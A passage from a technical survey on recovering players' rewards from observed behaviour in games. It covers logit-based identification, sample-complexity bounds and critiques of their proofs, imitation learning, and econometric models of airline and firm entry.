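That is still not enough to recover the payoff table. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, or 18 equations for 100 payoffs when each has ten actions. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduce the unknowns to d weights, θ, by assuming that payoffs are linear in d known features. The equations are then linear in θ, and the observer can recover θ if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank d.

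Suppose player 1 wins θ₁ from player 2 if both show heads and θ₂ if both show tails, and nothing changes hands if the coins differ. The true values are 3 and 1, and λ = 1. In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 51% of the time and player 2 shows heads 26% of the time. The two logit rules give

- 0.26 θ₁ − 0.74 θ₂ = log(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 0.04 for player 1,
- 0.51 θ₁ − 0.49 θ₂ = log(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05 for player 2.

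The solution is θ₁ ≈ 3 and θ₂ ≈ 1. Without noise, both players would show heads a quarter of the time, and the observer would learn only that θ₁ is three times θ₂. Both could be negative, which would mean player 1 wants to mismatch. With noise, the observer can also recover their sign and size.

The assumption that mismatches give zero reward is essential, because without it there are four payoffs and still only two equations. The following table for player 1 then explains the same play, even though player 1 prefers to mismatch.

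| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Player 1: tails | 3.09 | 0 |

In matching pennies, where θ₁ = θ₂, even the restricted form fails to identify the rewards. Both players choose each action with probability one half at every noise level, and both equations reduce to θ₁ = θ₂. As in the case without noise, the observer cannot tell how large the stakes are or which player wants to match.

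When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues keep the whole feasible set, subject to a bound on the size of θ. To allow for errors in the estimated policies, they accept every θ that satisfies the equations within a tolerance, which they shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of observations N grows. With high probability, the estimated set then contains every feasible θ, and its distance from the true set shrinks at a rate of 1/√N. This avoids the problem in noiseless matching pennies, where exact equations built from estimated frequencies almost always exclude the true reward.

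For Markov games with a fixed number of steps, the method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it recovers the action values, then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the reward. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds there and at every later step. Under the logit rule, the players' behaviour in a state depends only on differences between action values, so adding the same number to all of them does not change it. The rank condition can hold only if the features cannot represent such a change, so the assumed features, rather than the players' behaviour, remove the shaping ambiguity.

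Liao and colleagues tested both cases on one-shot games with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations. With two unknown weights and enough independent equations, the errors in the recovered payoffs fell at about the predicted rate. With six weights and six actions per player, the ten equations were not independent enough, and the recovered payoffs did not approach the true ones. In both cases, the equilibrium of the recovered game approached the observed one. Good predictions of play in the same game therefore do not show that the recovered payoffs are right.

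A test on a Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six steps gave the following average errors.

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues take this to confirm that the method is consistent. The policy errors do fall roughly as 1/√N, but doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced the reward error by only 8%, compared with the 29% that rate would imply. The reward error may be levelling off above zero, as it would if the data did not fully determine the rewards.

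### When the noise level is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows λ, but in practice the observer doesn't know how noisy the players are. The logit rule depends only on rewards divided by λ, so doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. The observer therefore can't distinguish a careful player in a low-stakes game from a careless player in a high-stakes game by their behaviour alone.

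*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem for zero-sum games with linear payoffs. In the coin game above, an observer who doesn't know λ can recover θ₁/λ = 3 and θ₂/λ = 1. Because λ is positive, these values determine the signs and ratio of the two payoffs, but not their size.

To separate the two, Virk and colleagues assume the observer knows the length of the weight vector θ, for example that it equals 1. Their method estimates θ/λ by least squares, then chooses λ so that θ has the right length. They prove that this determines both θ and λ exactly when the coefficient matrix has full rank and the players do not both choose their actions uniformly.

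The rank condition implies that play is non-uniform. If play is uniform, all the log-ratios are zero, so a full-rank system has only the solution θ = 0, which contradicts the assumed length of θ. Matching pennies fails both conditions. If the stake is the only unknown weight, its coefficient is zero in both equations, so stakes of 1 and −1 both fit with any λ.

Virk and colleagues compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues on games where the true λ was 2, using 10,000 observations.

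| Method | λ | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true λ halves every recovered weight, and since θ has length 1, that alone gives an error of 0.5. Assuming twice the true λ doubles the weights and gives an error of 1. The new method's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because it was given the true length of θ, which is outside knowledge just as λ is.

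If the assumed length is wrong, the estimates of λ and θ are wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are unaffected. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth to ten times the true length.

Multiplying a player's rewards by a positive number does not change its best responses, so an observer can ignore the scale of the rewards when predicting what a noiseless player would do in a new environment. The observer does need the scale to predict how the player would act with a different amount of noise, or to compare its rewards with money or with another player's rewards.

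## A grid world: estimating the set from samples and reusing the reward

So far, the observer has usually known the transition rule and the experts' policies exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate both from data, so the feasible set is an estimate too. Freihaut and Ramponi derive bounds on the number of samples needed to estimate the set. They also use a small grid world to test whether a recovered reward is more useful than a copy of the experts' behaviour.

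### Sampling the game

These bounds assume that the observer has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action the observer chooses. The observer can also look up what the experts do in any state, including states they never visit, which recordings of their play would not cover.

The algorithm is called uniform sampling. In each round, it

- draws one next state for every combination of a state and a joint action;
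- updates the estimated transition rule P̂, which is simply the observed frequencies;
- computes an upper limit on the remaining error, and stops once this is below a target.

If the experts play a pure equilibrium, observing them once in each state reveals their actions, so nearly all the samples go into estimating the transition rule.

### Comparing the true and estimated sets

Write 𝓡 for the true feasible set and 𝓡̂ for the estimated one. A learner who trains on some R̂ from the estimated set will reach an equilibrium π̂ of the estimated game. What matters is the Nash gap of π̂ in the true game, under a true reward R. Freihaut and Ramponi call the estimate accurate if, with probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions hold:

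- For every R in 𝓡 there is an R̂ in 𝓡̂ whose equilibria all have a gap of at most ε under R.
- For every R̂ in 𝓡̂ there is an R in 𝓡 under which all the equilibria of R̂ have a gap of at most ε.

The first condition stops the estimated set from being too small. A set containing every possible reward function would satisfy it, so the second condition is needed to stop the set from being too large.

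### How errors reach the reward

The proof gives each true reward a partner in the estimated set. Take a feasible reward with values V and losses A. Its partner has the same V and A, but uses P̂ instead of P. The two rewards then differ by

γ |Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)|.

For example, suppose the two-player game with states x and y has γ = 0.5, V(x) = 3 and V(y) = 6. A joint move from x to y succeeds 90% of the time, but the observer estimates 80%. The true reward for moving together is 3 − 0.5 · (0.9 · 6 + 0.1 · 3) = 0.15, and the matching reward under the estimate is 3 − 0.5 · (0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 3) = 0.3. The error of 0.1 in the probability causes an error of 0.15 in the reward.

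A mistake about the experts' actions is more serious because it puts the losses on the wrong joint actions. The error in a reward can then be as large as A, even if the observer knows the transition rule exactly.

The published proof starts from the faulty Lemma C.4, which lacks the free term F, so it provides partners for only a small part of the feasible set. We can fix this by giving the partner the same F as the true reward. F then cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so the error is the same as before.

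The proof needs a second small repair. Rewards have to stay between −R_max and R_max, but the partner may slightly exceed these limits. Freihaut and Ramponi shrink each entry by its own factor, which can make an unplayed action better than the expert's if the two were tied. Shrinking all of an agent's entries by the same factor preserves every inequality. If the partner differed from the true reward by at most η before shrinking, it differs by at most 2η afterwards.

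### How reward errors become a Nash gap

Suppose agent i deviates from π̂ in the true game. Write V for values in the true game and V̂ for values in the estimated game under R̂. The agent's gain is

V(deviation) − V(π̂) = [V(deviation) − V̂(deviation)] + [V̂(deviation) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. Each of the other two is the difference between the values of the same policies in two slightly different games. If η now bounds the error for every value function that can arise, then at every step the rewards differ by at most 2η and the discounted value of the next state differs by at most η. Over all future steps, these differences add up to at most 3η / (1 − γ) per bracket, so the gap is at most 6η / (1 − γ).

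Values can be as large as R_max / (1 − γ), and averaging N samples leaves an error that shrinks like 1/√N. So η is roughly γR_max / ((1 − γ)√N). Setting the gap equal to ε and solving for N gives the number of samples for each combination of a state and a joint action. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives the bound for pure equilibria, without constants and logarithms:

γ² R_max² |S| Π|A_i| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²).

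The fourth power arises because 1/(1 − γ) enters twice, once through the size of the values and once through the accumulation of errors, and solving for N squares the resulting 1/(1 − γ)².

### What the bound amounts to

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, ten states, five actions per player and ε = 0.1, the bound gives the following numbers.

| Players | Joint actions per state | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 × 10⁷ |
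| 2 | 25 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 125 | 1 × 10⁹ |

With the constants and logarithm printed in the proof and δ = 0.05, the two-player figure rises to about 10¹². However, a gap of 0.1 is a strict target when returns range from −10 to 10. A gap of 1 would require only a hundredth of the samples.

The first row is the single-agent case. For a fixed number of steps H, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved a bound of order H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ)) / ε² and showed that no method can do substantially better. Their bound grows with the square of the number of states, while the multi-agent bound grows linearly.

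The difference comes from a gap in the multi-agent proof. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error for one value function chosen before sampling. But the criterion covers every feasible reward, each with its own V, and the learner's equilibrium also depends on the data. A guarantee for all value functions at once may need |S| times as many samples, a total of 2 × 10⁹ for two players. A related theorem in the paper's appendix, on estimating the transition rule that one player faces, states the factor |S|², but the version in the main text has only |S|.

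The bound grows exponentially with the number of players. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that finding a Nash equilibrium is also exponentially hard in the worst case. But the corrected formula shows that the feasible set depends on far fewer transitions, because the inequalities involve only joint actions in which at most one player deviates. If each player has five actions, that is 9 of the 25 joint actions for two players and 13 of the 125 for three. In a game with ten states, an observer would have to sample 90 combinations of state and joint action instead of 250 for two players, and 130 instead of 1,250 for three.

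The other transitions matter once a learner looks for equilibria of the recovered reward, because those equilibria may involve joint actions far from the observed play. A learner that can train in the real game does not need to estimate these transitions.

### Why an accurate set can still mislead

In the battle of the sexes, a feasible reward led new players to an outcome with a gap of 12, even though the observer knew the equilibrium and the transition rule exactly. This is consistent with the bound because, with exact knowledge, the estimated and true feasible sets are identical, so every reward can be paired with itself and the criterion holds with ε = 0. For the misleading reward, the gap of its equilibria is then measured under that same reward, where it is zero.

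The estimated set also contains a good match for the true reward, but a learner can't identify it without knowing the true reward. To protect the learner, the criterion would have to limit the gap for every pair of a true and an estimated reward. The battle of the sexes shows that no amount of data can achieve this, because more samples make the estimate more accurate without shrinking the true set.

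For pure experts, the criterion is in fact so weak that the observer can satisfy it without sampling the transition rule at all:

- The own-action reward, which pays each player for its observed action, is a partner for every true reward. Its only equilibrium is the observed play, which has no gap under any reward in 𝓡.
- The zero reward is a partner for every estimated reward. It belongs to 𝓡, and no policy has a gap under it.

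So the observer only needs to see each of the ten states once. The remaining 200 million samples ensure that every true reward has an estimated reward close to it in every entry, and vice versa, but the criterion doesn't measure this. It would be better to require this closeness directly, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli do for a single agent.

### Noisy experts

For two experts in a quantal response equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi give a bound of order

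γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions of the two players, and Δ is the lowest probability with which either of them plays any action in any state. With five actions, Δ can be at most 0.2. In the two-player example, the bound is then 1.3 × 10¹¹ samples. It is 3 × 10¹³ for Δ = 0.05 and 2 × 10¹⁶ for Δ = 0.01.

Lowering the temperature λ makes Δ smaller because less noise makes bad actions rarer, although the appendix says that a small λ can keep Δ large. At λ = 0.25, the stag hunters can end up hunting hare only six times in a million, which makes 1/Δ⁴ about 10²¹.

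The factor Δ⁴ comes from the paper's error bound for noisy play. For player 1, with μ and ν as the two policies, the difference between a true reward and its partner is at most

(λ |log μ(a | s) − log μ̂(a | s)| + γ · transition error + R_max · error in ν) / (ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s)).

The division comes from how the proof constructs the partner. Player 1's average reward for an action combines several rewards, and the proof changes only one of them to correct the entire error in the average. If player 2 plays b only 6% of the time, player 1's reward against b has to change by about 17 times that error.

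We can avoid this by spreading the correction evenly. Take V and B from the earlier formula for noisy play, and let the partner be

R̂(s, a, b) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) + B(s, a, b) + c(s, a),

with c(s, a) chosen so that B + c averages to λ log μ̂(a | s) when player 2 plays ν̂. The partner then differs from the true reward by at most

γ |Σ_s′ (P̂ − P) V(s′)| + λ |log μ̂(a | s) − log μ(a | s)| + |Σ_b (ν̂(b | s) − ν(b | s)) B(s, a, b)|,

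and nothing is divided by a small probability.

In the stag hunt with λ = 1, each hunter hunts hare about 6% of the time. Suppose the observer estimates 5% for both. The published bound then allows an error of about 80 in hunter 1's payoff when both hunt hare, although the true payoffs only range from 0 to 3. The even correction only has to lower both of hunter 1's payoffs for hare by 0.16 and both of his payoffs for stag by 0.02.

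Rare actions still have a cost, because it takes about 1/(μe²) observations to estimate log μ to within e. This adds a term of order |S|λ² / (Δ(1 − γ)²ε²) to the number of samples. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.05, that is about 2 million, far fewer than the 200 million for the transition rule. So a rarely played action leaves some rewards poorly determined, but it doesn't make the set of possible rewards very hard to estimate. (Shrinking the partner to keep it below R_max is not an option here, since smaller rewards would make a noisy player behave differently. The observer has to allow slightly larger rewards instead.)

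In any case, the published proof does not establish the factor Δ⁴. An inequality in Lemma E.7 requires 1/(ν ν̂) to be smaller than a quantity that falls to zero as the sample grows. But ν and ν̂ are probabilities, so 1/(ν ν̂) is always at least 1. The lemma cited for this step instead bounds the difference between 1/ν and 1/ν̂, which does shrink as the sample grows.

### The 3×3 grid

Freihaut and Ramponi tested recovered rewards on a grid of nine squares, adapted from a 2003 paper by Hu and Wellman. Two agents each try to reach their own goal. The experts learned a pure equilibrium with Nash Q-learning, a method from the same paper. It updates action values assuming that everyone will play an equilibrium from the next state on.

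The observer watched these experts in a world where moves always succeed, and estimated the feasible set by uniform sampling. To pick one reward per agent, the observer used a random version of maximum-margin selection. It draws a random reward and looks for the closest feasible one that also makes the experts' actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. The experiment compared this method with behaviour cloning, which copies the experts' actions, by testing both in three worlds.

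| World | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Copying did better at first, while samples were few |
| "Up" succeeds half the time in some squares | Copying still did reasonably well, but the recovered reward did better with more samples |
| Obstacle in the middle | The copy of agent 1 never reached its goal, which gave the largest possible gap, and the recovered reward did better |

It makes sense that copying does better in the original world, since it needs only the experts' action in each state, while the recovered reward also depends on where the other actions lead. The obstacle reverses this because it blocks the route agent 1 copied, whereas a learner with a reward for reaching the goal can search for another route.

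So a recovered reward can transfer where copied behavior fails, as in the example of the commuter and the closed bridge. But the test uses only one grid and one selection rule, which is too little to show how often this happens. The paper also doesn't report the discount factor or how much the results varied between runs.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the sample bounds. There are 81 pairs of positions and, if each agent can move in four directions, 16 joint moves, which makes 1,296 combinations. The charts go up to 8,000 samples, or about six per combination, and when moves always succeed, one sample is enough to show where a combination leads. For a game of this size, with γ = 0.9 and ε a tenth of R_max, the bound would be 10⁹ samples.

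The form of the reward may have mattered more than the number of samples. As printed, the selection programme lets each agent's reward depend only on the state, here the positions of both agents. If rewards could also depend on actions, the own-action reward would be feasible, with a margin of 2R_max in every state. A learner that maximised it would keep walking into the obstacle, just like the copy. A reward for being in a certain place doesn't have this problem. Restricting rewards to states suits a game about reaching goals, but the earlier single-agent results showed that it can make the estimated set very sensitive to small errors.

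Finally, the comparison favors the reward learner because it gets information about the new world that the copy lacks. To use the reward there, the learner has to know or explore the new transition rule and then solve the new game, which is easy on nine squares but not in large games.

### When a copy is enough

If the game stays the same, an observer with a generative model can copy a pure equilibrium exactly, with a Nash gap of zero. Copying is harder for an observer who has only recordings of the experts playing.

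*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues (2024) with the first study that explicitly aimed for a small Nash gap when imitating any number of players. They showed that matching the experts' value is much like the single-agent problem. Achieving a small gap is harder, because a player who deviates can lead the others into states that the experts rarely or never visited.

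Suppose the experts reach some state in one game out of 1,000, and a copy of player 1 plays badly there, which lowers its reward by 10. The copy loses only 0.01 per game on average as long as both players follow the copied policies. But if player 2 can steer every game into that state, the copy loses 10 each time. In a zero-sum game, player 2 gains what player 1 loses, so the copy has a large gap even though it reproduces the experts' results almost perfectly.

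In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues proved a bound for copying in two-player zero-sum games that depends on this ratio, which they call a concentrability coefficient. It measures how much more often a state comes up when one player responds optimally to the copy than it did in the experts' play. If the best response leads to states the experts never visited, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also shows that a learner that cannot query the experts can't avoid this dependence, even if it knows the transition rule.

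*Matching Multiple Experts* reaches a similar conclusion for an idealised learner that matches the experts' behaviour perfectly. The gap is guaranteed to have a useful limit only if the experts visit every state and the learner matches how often they take each action in each state, not just how often they visit each state. The paper suggests adding recordings of weaker players, who would make mistakes that the experts don't.

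Noisy experts make such mistakes themselves, and Freihaut and Ramponi see the wider coverage as an advantage of noise. With little noise, though, the experts rarely reach the extra states. If an expert makes a certain mistake six times in a million, an opponent who steers towards a state reachable only through that mistake may reach it over 150,000 times as often as the experts do.

Recordings of a pure equilibrium reveal even less about rewards than about behaviour. As with a single agent, they never show where a deviation would lead, so they can't determine the feasible set unless the observer knows the transition rule from another source. Freihaut and Ramponi leave fixed recordings to future work, and expect that setting to need different coverage assumptions from the single-agent case.

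## Airline entry: bounds on payoffs from many markets

Economists face the same inverse problem when they see which firms enter a market but not what the firms earn there. *Empirical models of discrete games* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) extended models of one person's choices to games. An airline deciding whether to fly a route is playing such a game, because the route is worth less to it if a rival flies it too.

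Unlike the observer of a single equilibrium, the economist sees many markets and assumes that the same few parameters determine payoffs in all of them. In these models, if different firms enter similar markets, the economist attributes the difference to unobserved parts of profit.

### Two firms and one route

Suppose firm i earns 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it earns

x_i + ε_i − θ_i · 1[the rival enters],

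where x_i stands for features the analyst observes, such as the size of the cities, ε_i is a shock that only the firms see, and θ_i is the loss from competition. To keep the numbers simple, let x_i be 0 and let the two shocks be independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) analyses a game of this form. If both losses are 0.5, the pure equilibria are as follows.

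| Shocks | Who enters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both above 0.5 | Both firms | 0.25 |
| Only firm 1's above 0.5 | Firm 1 | 0.25 |
| Only firm 2's above 0.5 | Firm 2 | 0.25 |
| Both below 0.5 | Either firm alone | 0.25 |

In the last row, each firm would make a profit alone and a loss against a rival, so there are two equilibria. The model doesn't determine which one occurs, so it implies only that firm 1 enters alone on between 25% and 50% of routes.

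Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, called such a model incomplete and distinguished it from an incoherent model, which predicts no outcome for some shocks. A model restricted to pure strategies is incoherent if, for example, one firm wants to enter only markets that its rival enters, while the rival wants to enter only markets that the first firm stays out of, as in matching pennies.

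Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the problem by predicting the number of entrants, which is one in both equilibria. This stops working when firms differ enough. With three firms, a large firm may enter alone in one equilibrium, while two small firms enter in another.

### The identified set

Suppose the analyst sees both firms on 25% of routes and each firm alone on 37.5%. The losses must then satisfy

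(1 − θ_1)(1 − θ_2) = 0.25 and θ_2(1 − θ_1) ≤ 0.375 ≤ θ_2.

The equation gives the probability that both firms enter. The inequalities bound the probability that firm 1 enters alone. The lower bound is the probability of shocks for which this is the only equilibrium, and the upper bound adds the probability of shocks for which either firm could be the sole entrant. The pairs that satisfy all three conditions form the identified set. They lie on a curve along which θ_1 runs from 0.375 to 0.6, and each point corresponds to a different rule for selecting the equilibrium.

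| θ_1 | θ_2 | Who enters when either firm could |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.6 | Always firm 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Each firm half the time |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | Always firm 1 |

An analyst who assumed that firm 1 always gets the route would arrive at a single answer, the one in the last row. If the firms actually split the ambiguous routes evenly, that answer would overstate firm 1's loss and understate firm 2's.

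Like the feasible reward set, the identified set contains all payoffs consistent with the observed behavior. But for a single route where only firm 1 enters, the feasible set would impose only one inequality per firm, and payoffs of zero would satisfy both. The identified set excludes losses of zero because both firms would then enter every route. The analyst can rule them out by assuming a distribution for the shocks, which fixes the scale of the payoffs, and assuming that θ_1 and θ_2 are the same on every route.

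The two sets also treat multiple equilibria differently. The feasible set starts from one known equilibrium, whereas the identified set allows equilibrium selection to differ from route to route. Unlike the stricter definition in the battle of the sexes, the identified set does not require the payoffs to explain every equilibrium of the true game.

### A variable that shifts only one firm's profit

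Now suppose that firm 2 receives a subsidy of 0.3 on some routes. If both losses are 0.5, both firms enter 40% of those routes, so

(1 − θ_1)(1.3 − θ_2) = 0.4.

Subtracting the earlier equation gives 0.3(1 − θ_1) = 0.15, so θ_1 = 0.5 and then θ_2 = 0.5. The identified set is now a single point, with no assumption about selection.

Economists call this an exclusion restriction because the subsidy enters firm 2's profit but is excluded from firm 1's. The restriction fails if firm 2 uses the subsidy to cut fares. If those cuts raised firm 1's loss on subsidised routes to only 0.51, the same calculation would give losses of about 0.53 and 0.47.

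A large enough subsidy makes firm 2 enter regardless of what firm 1 does. Firm 1 then faces a single-agent problem, and the share of routes it enters is 1 − θ_1. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) bases a theorem on this argument, which is called identification at infinity. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) combine it with exclusion restrictions in their work on discrete games, which they applied to contractors bidding for highway projects in California. Variables in real data rarely take such extreme values, but less extreme variation can still shrink the feasible reward set.

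### US airline routes

Ciliberto and Tamer studied 2,742 US markets in the second quarter of 2001. A market is a trip between two airports, in either direction and with or without a change of planes. There are six players: American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized airlines, and a group of small low-cost carriers. That makes 64 possible combinations of entrants. About 7% of the markets had no carrier, 31% had one and 1% had all six.

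The model assumes that airlines know one another's profits, play a pure equilibrium and face normally distributed shocks unrelated to the observed market features. It makes no assumption about which equilibrium they play, and the selection rule can differ from market to market.

To test a set of parameters, a computer draws shocks for each market and lists all the equilibria. Each equilibrium outcome adds to the upper bound on its own probability, and it also adds to the lower bound if it is the only equilibrium. The parameters fit if the observed frequencies lie between the bounds, and the estimate is the set of parameters that a test doesn't reject at the 95% level. The ranges below therefore include sampling error as well as ambiguity about which equilibrium the airlines play.

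| Carrier that enters | Effect on each rival's profit |
|---|---|
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Medium-sized airlines | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

The units depend on the assumed size of the shocks, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Every range excludes zero, and Southwest's entry hurts rivals more than American's or Delta's does. When Ciliberto and Tamer forced all six effects to be equal, they got a range of −14.2 to −10.6, which does not overlap Delta's.

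In simulations of the model with separate effects, 95% of markets had multiple equilibria that differed in which carriers entered, and 52% had equilibria that differed in how many entered. A method that predicts only the number of entrants would therefore have failed in about half the markets.

The model fits individual markets less well. The observed set of carriers was among the predicted equilibria in only 33% of markets, even though matching any one equilibrium counted as a success. That is still much better than guessing among the 64 possible outcomes.

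The exclusion restrictions are also open to doubt. The estimates in the table rely on the assumption that two variables affect only an airline's own profit: its airport presence, meaning the share of routes from the two airports that it already serves, and a cost measure based on the detour through its nearest hub. But passengers may prefer an airline with many flights from their airport, which would hurt its rivals. When Ciliberto and Tamer let airport presence affect rivals too, they found that American's entry reduced rivals' profits more where American's airport presence was larger. This is evidence against the first exclusion, and without it, only the cost measure remains as an excluded variable. Airport presence may also respond to the unobserved shocks, because airlines choose their networks.

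To test how useful the payoffs are, Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport. In their main specification, the share of the airport's 93 markets without service fell by about 64%, and Southwest could serve up to 47% of the new markets. The second figure is a change in an upper bound, so it doesn't predict how many markets Southwest would actually enter. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began selling one-stop or connecting trips to 43 cities outside the old limits. This matched the direction of the prediction, though Ciliberto and Tamer worried that their method overstated the effect.

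Bounding each outcome separately can give a larger set of payoffs than the exact one, because it ignores the requirement that the selection probabilities add up to 1. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, this does not happen with two firms and pure equilibria, and Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari later found a way to compute the exact set for any number of players and other solution concepts. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) recovers the exact set for the two-firm game when mixed equilibria are also allowed, and approximates it with finite linear programmes. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, added fares to the model and found that ignoring airlines' entry decisions biases estimates of how passengers respond to prices.

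### Entry over time

Models of repeated entry usually assume that each firm sees only its own shock. The firm then seems to randomise from its rival's point of view, and its probability of entering gives an equation for its average profit, as with noisy play. Unlike a noisy player, though, the firm makes no mistakes, and it enters more often on days when entering is more profitable.

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2007), in *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games*, compare the number of these equations with the number of unknown payoffs. Suppose two firms each decide every period whether to be active, and the state records who was active last period. There are four states, so each firm's behaviour gives four equations, but its profit has 16 values, one for each state and joint action. With three firms, each firm has eight equations and 64 values. Two assumptions supply the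 missing equations.

| Assumption | Unknown payoffs per firm |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Profit doesn't depend on whether the rival was active last period | 8 |
| In addition, the payoff from being inactive is known | 4 |

The first assumption, an exclusion restriction, is that the rival's past affects the firm's profit only by affecting what the rival does now.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of this. A firm earns m if it is active alone and d if both firms are active, plus a shock from a standard normal distribution. The true values are m = 1.5 and d = −1.5, and firms consider only current profit. In one equilibrium, the firms use the past to decide who gets the market, so a firm that was active alone last period usually stays.

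- If its rival was active too, each is now active half the time. The firm's average profit before the shock must be 0, so 0.5m + 0.5d = 0.
- If its rival was inactive, the rival is now active 14% of the time and the firm 86% of the time. A normal shock produces 86% if average profit is 1.08, so 0.86m + 0.14d = 1.08.

The first equation gives d = −m, and the second then gives m = 1.5. The second equation came from the change in the rival's behaviour, as in the example of the hunter who faced two partners.

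The same game has another equilibrium in which both firms ignore the past and are active half the time in every state. Because the rival's behaviour never changes, the analyst repeatedly gets the equation 0.5m + 0.5d = 0. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler report that all four equations are independent in the first equilibrium, but only two are independent in this one. Counting equations is therefore not enough, because the payoffs of the same game can be identifiable in one equilibrium and not in another.

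The exclusion fails if a rival that was active last period has kept loyal customers. The firm's profit then depends directly on the rival's past, so m and d differ between the two cases, and there are two equations for four unknowns.

### The price of fixing one payoff

Assuming a known payoff for inactivity hides the shaping ambiguity without removing it. Suppose a firm pays 21 to enter, starts operating the next period, pays a fixed cost of 6 in each period it stays, and gets nothing when it leaves. With γ = 0.9, it behaves exactly like a firm that pays 30 to enter and 5 per period to stay, and gets 10 when it leaves. The lower fixed cost and the exit payment offset the higher entry cost.

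Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler set the exit value at 10 in their study of pubs, bakeries and other businesses in two Austrian towns. Their model could still match the firms' behaviour if the true value were 0. But if γ fell to 0.5, the two firms above would no longer behave alike. The one with an exit value of 10 would instead behave like a firm that pays 25 to enter and 10 to stay.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, warns that fixing a payoff in this way can reverse the predicted effect of a change in the discount factor or the transition rule. The predicted effect of a known tax or subsidy doesn't depend on the fixed payoff when there is only one firm, but it can in a game, because the tax changes one firm's behaviour, which affects its rivals like a change in the transition rule. The Austrian study simulated a tax on entry, so its predictions may depend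 on the assumed exit value. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) calls the assumption strong and shows how to relax it.

### Pooling markets that play different equilibria

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler follow the same firms over time and assume that these firms always behave the same way in the same state. An analyst who pools many markets must also assume that firms in every market play the same equilibrium. Bajari, Benkard and Levin make this assumption in *Estimating Dynamic Models*. Their payoff estimates are consistent if a single equilibrium generated the data, even when the game has other equilibria.

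The two-firm game has a third equilibrium, in which the firms take turns. Suppose firms play it in a quarter of markets and play the equilibrium where the active firm stays in the rest. In the pooled data, a firm that was the only one active stays active 68% of the time, and its rival enters 32% of the time. The analyst would estimate m at 1.3 instead of 1.5.

With independent private shocks and a single equilibrium, both firms should be active in 0.68 × 0.32, or 22%, of these cases. They are both active in only 12%, because in either equilibrium one firm usually stays out when the other enters. The survey describes a test by De Paula and Tang based on this kind of dependence. The test can't distinguish a mixture of equilibria from unobserved differences between markets. Those differences also make competition look less harmful than it is, because profitable markets attract many firms. In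 two applications that the survey cites, allowing for them made the estimated effects of competition significantly larger.

### When rivals barely change their behaviour

An extra equation helps little if it is almost the same as the previous one. In the example, the rival's probability of being active fell from 50% to 14%. If it had fallen only to 49%, the analyst would find m − d by dividing the change in the firm's average profit by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the measured change would shift the answer by 1.

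Liu and Lin calculate that, with two states, two actions per player and no restrictions on payoffs, the analyst needs three different policies from the rival and two transition rules to recover a firm's payoffs up to a constant. If the rival's policies are ten times closer together, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data. When a payoff depends on two rivals jointly, the factor is 10,000, because the analyst can identify the joint effect of independent rivals only when both change their behaviour.

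In the airline data, American and Southwest both appear on 241 routes, giving 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, but Southwest is active in 95.4% of them. With unrestricted payoffs, the equations have rank 42 out of a possible 48. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence has an interval 52.7 units wide, while the observed behaviour spans 8.9 units on the same scale. Narrowing the interval to that span would take roughly 35 times as much information.

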